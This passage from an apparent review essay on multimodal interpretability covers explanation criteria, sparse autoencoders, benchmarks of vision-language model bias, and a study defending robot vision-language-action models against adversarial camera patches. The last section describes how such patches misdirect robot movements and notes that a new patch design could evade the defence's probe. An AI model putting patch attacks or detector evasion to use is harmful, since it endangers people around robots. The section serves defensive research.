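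Even when dataset examples show each image with its question, the reader has to guess whether the image or the question matters for the activation. An auditor could find out by swapping the questions between images and measuring the activations again, much as MAIA-style agents test their labels.

### The pneumonia example

Chirag Agarwal's *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) argues that researchers should stop explaining each kind of input separately. In its main example, a model receives a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and answers that the patient has pneumonia, but a clinician finds no sign of it in the X-ray. An auditor explains each input on its own, using a heatmap that marks regions of the lungs and a text method that marks words such as "fatigue". Both explanations look sensible, and together they suggest that the model weighed the X-ray against the notes.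 In fact, it ignored the X-ray and relied on the phrase "common cold".

A heatmap can mislead like this because it usually shows how much each part of a picture matters relative to the others, so some region will rank highest even if the picture hardly affects the answer. Similarly, Agarwal points out that a model may attend strongly to a region and still give the same answer when that region is masked.

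The example is an illustration, with no named model or measurements. But the danger is plausible, and Agarwal cites a review of radiology systems as evidence that some predict disease from text templates alone. Anyone who can run the model could also detect this fault by replacing the X-ray with a blank image.

### What a joint explanation should satisfy

Agarwal demands three properties. *Modality influence* concerns what happens when one kind of input, or modality, disappears. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the complete input $x$, and let $x_{-m}$ be the same input with modality $m$ replaced by something neutral, such as a blank image. If $\mathcal{E}_m$ is the explanation for that modality, the two changes to compare are

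$$\Delta f_m = |f(x) - f(x_{-m})|, \qquad \Delta \mathcal{E}_m = \lVert \mathcal{E}_m(x) - \mathcal{E}_m(x_{-m}) \rVert$$

Agarwal requires that constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \ge 0$ exist such that $\Delta \mathcal{E}_m \ge \alpha_m \Delta f_m - \beta_m$ for all inputs. For example, if removing the image changes the answer a lot (a large $\Delta f_m$), the explanation for the image has to change too ($\Delta \mathcal{E}_m$).

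He also wants an explanation to change little when the modality has no influence, but the formula does not require this. In the pneumonia example, blanking the X-ray does not change the model's output, so $\Delta f_m = 0$ and the condition becomes $\Delta \mathcal{E}_m \ge -\beta_m$. Every explanation satisfies this, including the misleading heatmap. The definition would also need an upper limit on $\Delta \mathcal{E}_m$.

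*Synergistic faithfulness* tests the parts that the explanation marks as important. The auditor makes one copy of the input that keeps only the marked parts of modality $m$ and another that removes only those parts. The explanation passes if

$$|f(x) - f(x^{\text{keep}}_m)| \le \epsilon^{\text{keep}}_m \quad\text{and}\quad |f(x) - f(x^{\text{remove}}_m)| \ge \epsilon^{\text{remove}}_m$$

for every modality. This does catch the heatmap, because removing the marked lung regions leaves the diagnosis unchanged. But it can also reject a correct explanation. If the X-ray and the notes are each enough for the diagnosis, removing the evidence from either one changes nothing, and both look irrelevant. Finding that kind of overlap requires removing the two together, which the definition does not include.

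*Unified stability* limits how much an explanation may change when the input barely changes. If $\eta$ is a small change to modality $m$, the explanation for modality $n$ must satisfy

$$\lVert \mathcal{E}_n(x_1,\dots,x_m+\eta,\dots,x_M) - \mathcal{E}_n(x) \rVert \le L\,\lVert \eta \rVert$$

for some constant $L$. Agarwal applies this both to the changed modality itself, when the change preserves meaning, and to the others. In his example, a captioning model describes a white dog next to a bicycle. A slight change to the photograph leaves the caption as it was, but the concept scores that are supposed to explain it shift until "memes" ranks above "puppy" and "labrador".

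An explanation's stability and faithfulness can conflict where the model itself is unstable. If an almost invisible change to an image makes a network label a school bus as an ostrich, a faithful explanation has to change abruptly too. An auditor looking for adversarial weaknesses will care most about those inputs.

### Sparse autoencoders and cross-modal effects

Agarwal also claims that sparse autoencoders cannot show how modalities influence each other. He says researchers either train one per modality, which hides any shared structure, or train one on the combined input, which soon becomes intractable.

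Training autoencoders on images as well as text has proved computationally practical. An autoencoder usually processes the activations of one token at a time, so adding images gives it more training examples without making each one larger. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained a dictionary of about 32,000 features on 1.5 billion image and text tokens from a generative model. Tokens from the question can also carry information about the image, because the model's attention heads have moved it there. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses this to train its autoencoders on text tokens alone, on the grounds that multimodal ability emerges when these tokens attend to the image.

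It is harder to establish whether the resulting features really combine image and text. Lanza and colleagues examined 5,000 of the 131,072 features in a LLaVA-NeXT dictionary and classed 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. They counted a feature as multimodal if the descriptions from its top pictures and its top texts had a similarity in meaning of at least 0.8. The multimodal count rises to 223 with a threshold of 0.7 and falls to 23 with a threshold of 0.9.

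This definition covers features for a single concept that appears in both image and text, such as a picture of a dog and the word "dog". A feature that responds only when the image shows a cloudy lung and the text mentions a cough would have a different description for each modality, so the procedure would assign it to just one. It would therefore miss the interaction that concerns Agarwal.

Results from CLIP-type models partly support his claim. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on the image and text embeddings of four such models and looked for image and text features that were active on the same image-caption pairs. An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions was 0.42, where 0 would mean the same direction.

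They explain why a single dictionary then splits the concept. Suppose that $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ in an image and its caption, and that the concept has the direction $\phi_i$ for images and $\psi_i$ for text. The two embeddings are

$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

If its dictionary is large enough, an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct embeddings does best by giving $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ separate entries. An auditor who finds a biased feature from its images and switches it off may therefore leave its text counterpart in place. To address this, Lee and colleagues keep separate dictionaries and match their entries afterwards. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) instead constrains the visual side during training.

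Agarwal also wrote that multimodal models have nothing like the circuits that researchers trace in language models. Yang and colleagues have since traced some circuits in Gemma 3. They replaced parts of each layer with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a part's output from its input. This let them calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Features that combine visual and semantic concepts appeared only in the higher layers. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise traced the nouns and adjectives in captions back to small regions of the image.

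These circuits weaken Agarwal's claim but do not fully answer it. To make the calculation possible, Yang and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed at their values for one input. The graph therefore shows what information passed from the picture to the words, but not why the model attended to that part of the picture, and the question may have its influence there. They also intervened on the version of the model with transcoders, and judged the changes in its answers qualitatively.

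### A joint explanation without access to the model's internals

Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, responded to Agarwal's criticism with a method that needs only inputs and outputs. LEMON divides the picture into regions and the text into words, hides random selections of them, and records how the output changes. Let $z$ be a list with a 1 for every part that stays visible and a 0 for every hidden part. LEMON then fits the simple function

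$$g(z) = \beta_0 + z^{T}\beta$$

to the recorded outputs, giving more weight to inputs close to the original. A penalty encourages it to drop whole modalities that contribute little. The weights in $\beta$ show which parts matter, and their total for each modality gives its share.

Qin and colleagues applied LEMON to a model that diagnoses abnormalities from a chest X-ray, clinical text and vital signs. Over 24 cases, the average shares were 0.68 for the image, 0.26 for the text and 0.06 for the vital signs. The image evidence overlapped well with the regions radiologists had marked. If the model had ignored the X-ray, as the model in Agarwal's example did, the image share should have been close to zero.

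The function $g$ only adds up separate contributions, so it has no term for evidence that matters only in combination. It can measure how much a model relies on each modality but cannot show that a cough changed how the model used the X-ray. It also ranked the parts less consistently across repeated runs on CLIP, with an average rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.92 for DIME, a slower method.

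### Answers that come from expectation

Many errors of generative models arise because the language side makes a different answer more likely than the one in the picture. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known demonstration. "Biased" here means inclined towards a familiar answer, not unfair to groups of people. The team altered pictures of well-known things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five commercial models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

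All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the benchmark they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers were the familiar one that the researchers had predicted. The table gives the average accuracy for each subject.

| Subject | Change to the picture | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 |
| Logos | An element such as a stripe changed | 6.13 |
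| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | Altered so that the well-known answer is wrong | 50.87 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44 |

The illusions raise the average because guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions right and because that row also includes unaltered illusions. The other six subjects average 11.4%.

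To find the cause, Vo and colleagues changed the pictures. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and lowered the share of familiar answers to 35.12%, so the background helps trigger those answers. Writing the subject's name on the picture, as in a mild typographic attack, lowered accuracy by two to six points. Telling the models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on the picture, hardly helped.

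They also trained a linear probe on image encoders to count legs, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The information therefore reaches the language model, which apparently fails to use it. This explanation is less certain for the five commercial models, because their weights aren't public and the probe must have used the encoders of other models. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did about as badly when Vo and colleagues tested them later, but their developers have since released stronger models.

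This work used neither feature visualisation nor dataset examples. Dataset examples would probably have missed the fault because ordinary collections contain hardly any Adidas logos with four stripes. They can miss a trojan's trigger because it is similarly rare.

### Four stages between the picture and the answer

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, published in September 2026, tried to find where expectation takes over. Their models fill a gap in a caption. One example is "Some women are playing __ on the beach", with a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. The expected word is "volleyball". The researchers divided the task into four stages and tested the first three with plain questions:

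1. Identifying the evidence: "Is soccer being played in the image?"
2. Identifying the relationship: "Are the women playing soccer?" and "Are the men playing volleyball?"
3. Rejecting a misleading cue: "Are the women playing volleyball?" and "Are the men playing soccer?"
4. Deciding: filling the gap.

The comparison covers two groups of cases. In both, the model filled the gap wrongly when it had only the text. In the biased cases it kept the wrong word after receiving the picture, and in the corrected cases it changed to the right one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the biased cases, then for the corrected cases.

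| Model | Evidence | Relationship | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9 / 98.7 | 87.5 / 94.4 | 16.1 / 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1 / 78.2 | 74.4 / 89.4 | 25.6 / 57.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4 / 93.9 | 88.6 / 95.8 | 25.0 / 52.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8 / 95.4 | 83.8 / 97.5 | 29.7 / 61.1 |

The average gaps between the groups are 9.8, 10.7 and 33.7 percentage points. Fang and colleagues conclude that failing to exclude misleading cues is a critical step in the error. The evidence for this is weaker than the large gap suggests. The right answer is always "yes" in the first two stages and always "no" in the third, so a model that tends to say yes will seem to fail at the third. In the beach example, the third stage also asks about the wrong word that the model filled in the blank with, so a wrong answer there may only repeat the final error.

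The team measured the strength of the expectation from the probabilities that the model assigns without the picture. If $\hat{w}$ is its text-only answer and $w^{\text{gold}}$ the right one, the linguistic prior is

$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w})}{P(\hat{w}) + P(w^{\text{gold}})}$$

If the probabilities were 0.30 for "volleyball" and 0.01 for "soccer", for example, the strength of the prior would be about 0.97. A second measure, cross-modal coverage, is the share of the relevant visual details that the caption already mentions, as judged by human annotators. Across 2,839 captions, all five models tested made more errors when the prior was stronger, and four of them made fewer when coverage was greater.

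Even when a model answered every question in the first three stages correctly, a strong expectation still slightly lowered its accuracy on the final word. Accuracy was 92.6–98.3% when the prior was below 0.99 and 89.9–95.6% when it was higher. The drop was between 1.8 and 7.8 points per model, though some of the groups are small (one has 43 cases). Most errors therefore already show up in the earlier questions.

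To test the effect of wording, Fang and colleagues made 100 pairs of captions per model. The captions in each pair describe the same details but create different expectations, for example by replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her". A weaker expectation could change the final word even though the model still answered the earlier questions correctly. The researchers selected pairs in which the new wording weakened the expectation, and they say the results show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

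They call their analysis mechanistic, but it uses only the models' answers and output probabilities. They examined no units and used no visualisations or dataset examples, and they do not claim that the models work through the four stages in order. They also tested no repair, and they warn that suppressing the language model's expectations might damage the general knowledge that makes these models useful.

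### Patches that mislead robots

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. An attacker can make the robot move wrongly by placing an adversarial patch in the camera's view. In *Detect and Suppress* (October 2026), Horiba, Aoki and colleagues located a sparse feature that responds to such patches and tried to suppress it.

They trained autoencoders on the internal activations of two such models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and SmolVLA, while the models performed tasks without an attack. They then ran ten trials in which a patch appeared and disappeared, and calculated the correlation between each feature's activation and the patch's presence. They chose the feature whose correlation exceeded 0.6 in the most trials. This procedure requires a sample of the attack, but nobody has to look at pictures or interpret the feature.

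Suppressing the feature all the time disrupts normal behaviour, so a linear probe first estimates from the model's activations whether a patch is present. For each input token $r$, the defence changes the activations $h_r$ to

$$\tilde{h}_r = h_r - g\,\lambda\,z\,d$$

where $g$ is 1 if the probe detects a patch and 0 otherwise, $z$ is the feature's activation, $d$ is its direction and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Strengths of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best against patches that come and go, which means removing only part of the feature's contribution.

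The table shows the percentage of 500 runs that succeeded on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated robot-arm tasks. In the main test, the patch appeared three or ten times per run, for ten camera frames each time.

| Attack | $\pi_{0.5}$ alone | $\pi_{0.5}$ with defence | SmolVLA alone | SmolVLA with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 54.4 | 54.6 | 41.4 | 36.6 |
| Three appearances | 46.8 | 49.2 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
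| Ten appearances | 26.0 | 32.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Patch always visible | 12.4 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The largest gain against the optimised patch is 6.4 points, or 32 more successful runs out of 500. With samples of this size, the smaller gains could easily be due to chance, as could SmolVLA's loss without an attack. For $\pi_{0.5}$ with ten appearances, the defence did better than a version with perfect patch detection (29.2%), which suggests considerable random variation. When the patch stayed in view, suppressing the feature did not help, even though perfect detection was then trivial.

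The defence worked much better against a plain picture of a robot gripper pasted into the camera image. This picture did more damage than the optimised patch, although nobody had optimised it. With ten appearances, it lowered the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ to 4.4%, and the defence raised this to 33.6%. Horiba and colleagues trained a separate probe on the gripper picture for this test.

They also suppressed randomly chosen features for comparison. This sometimes improved the success rate, but by less than suppressing the selected feature, and sometimes lowered it. The result supports selecting the feature by its correlation with the patch.

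The probe's weakness is its dependence on the attacks used to train it. After training on the optimised patch, it detected every frame with a random-noise patch but only 5.74% of frames with a white patch and 2.17% of those with a black one. An attacker who designs a different kind of patch might well avoid detection, and Horiba and colleagues leave unseen attacks and physical robots to future work. The robot's instruction also stayed the same throughout each attack, so the experiment does not show whether the feature's effect depends on the instruction.
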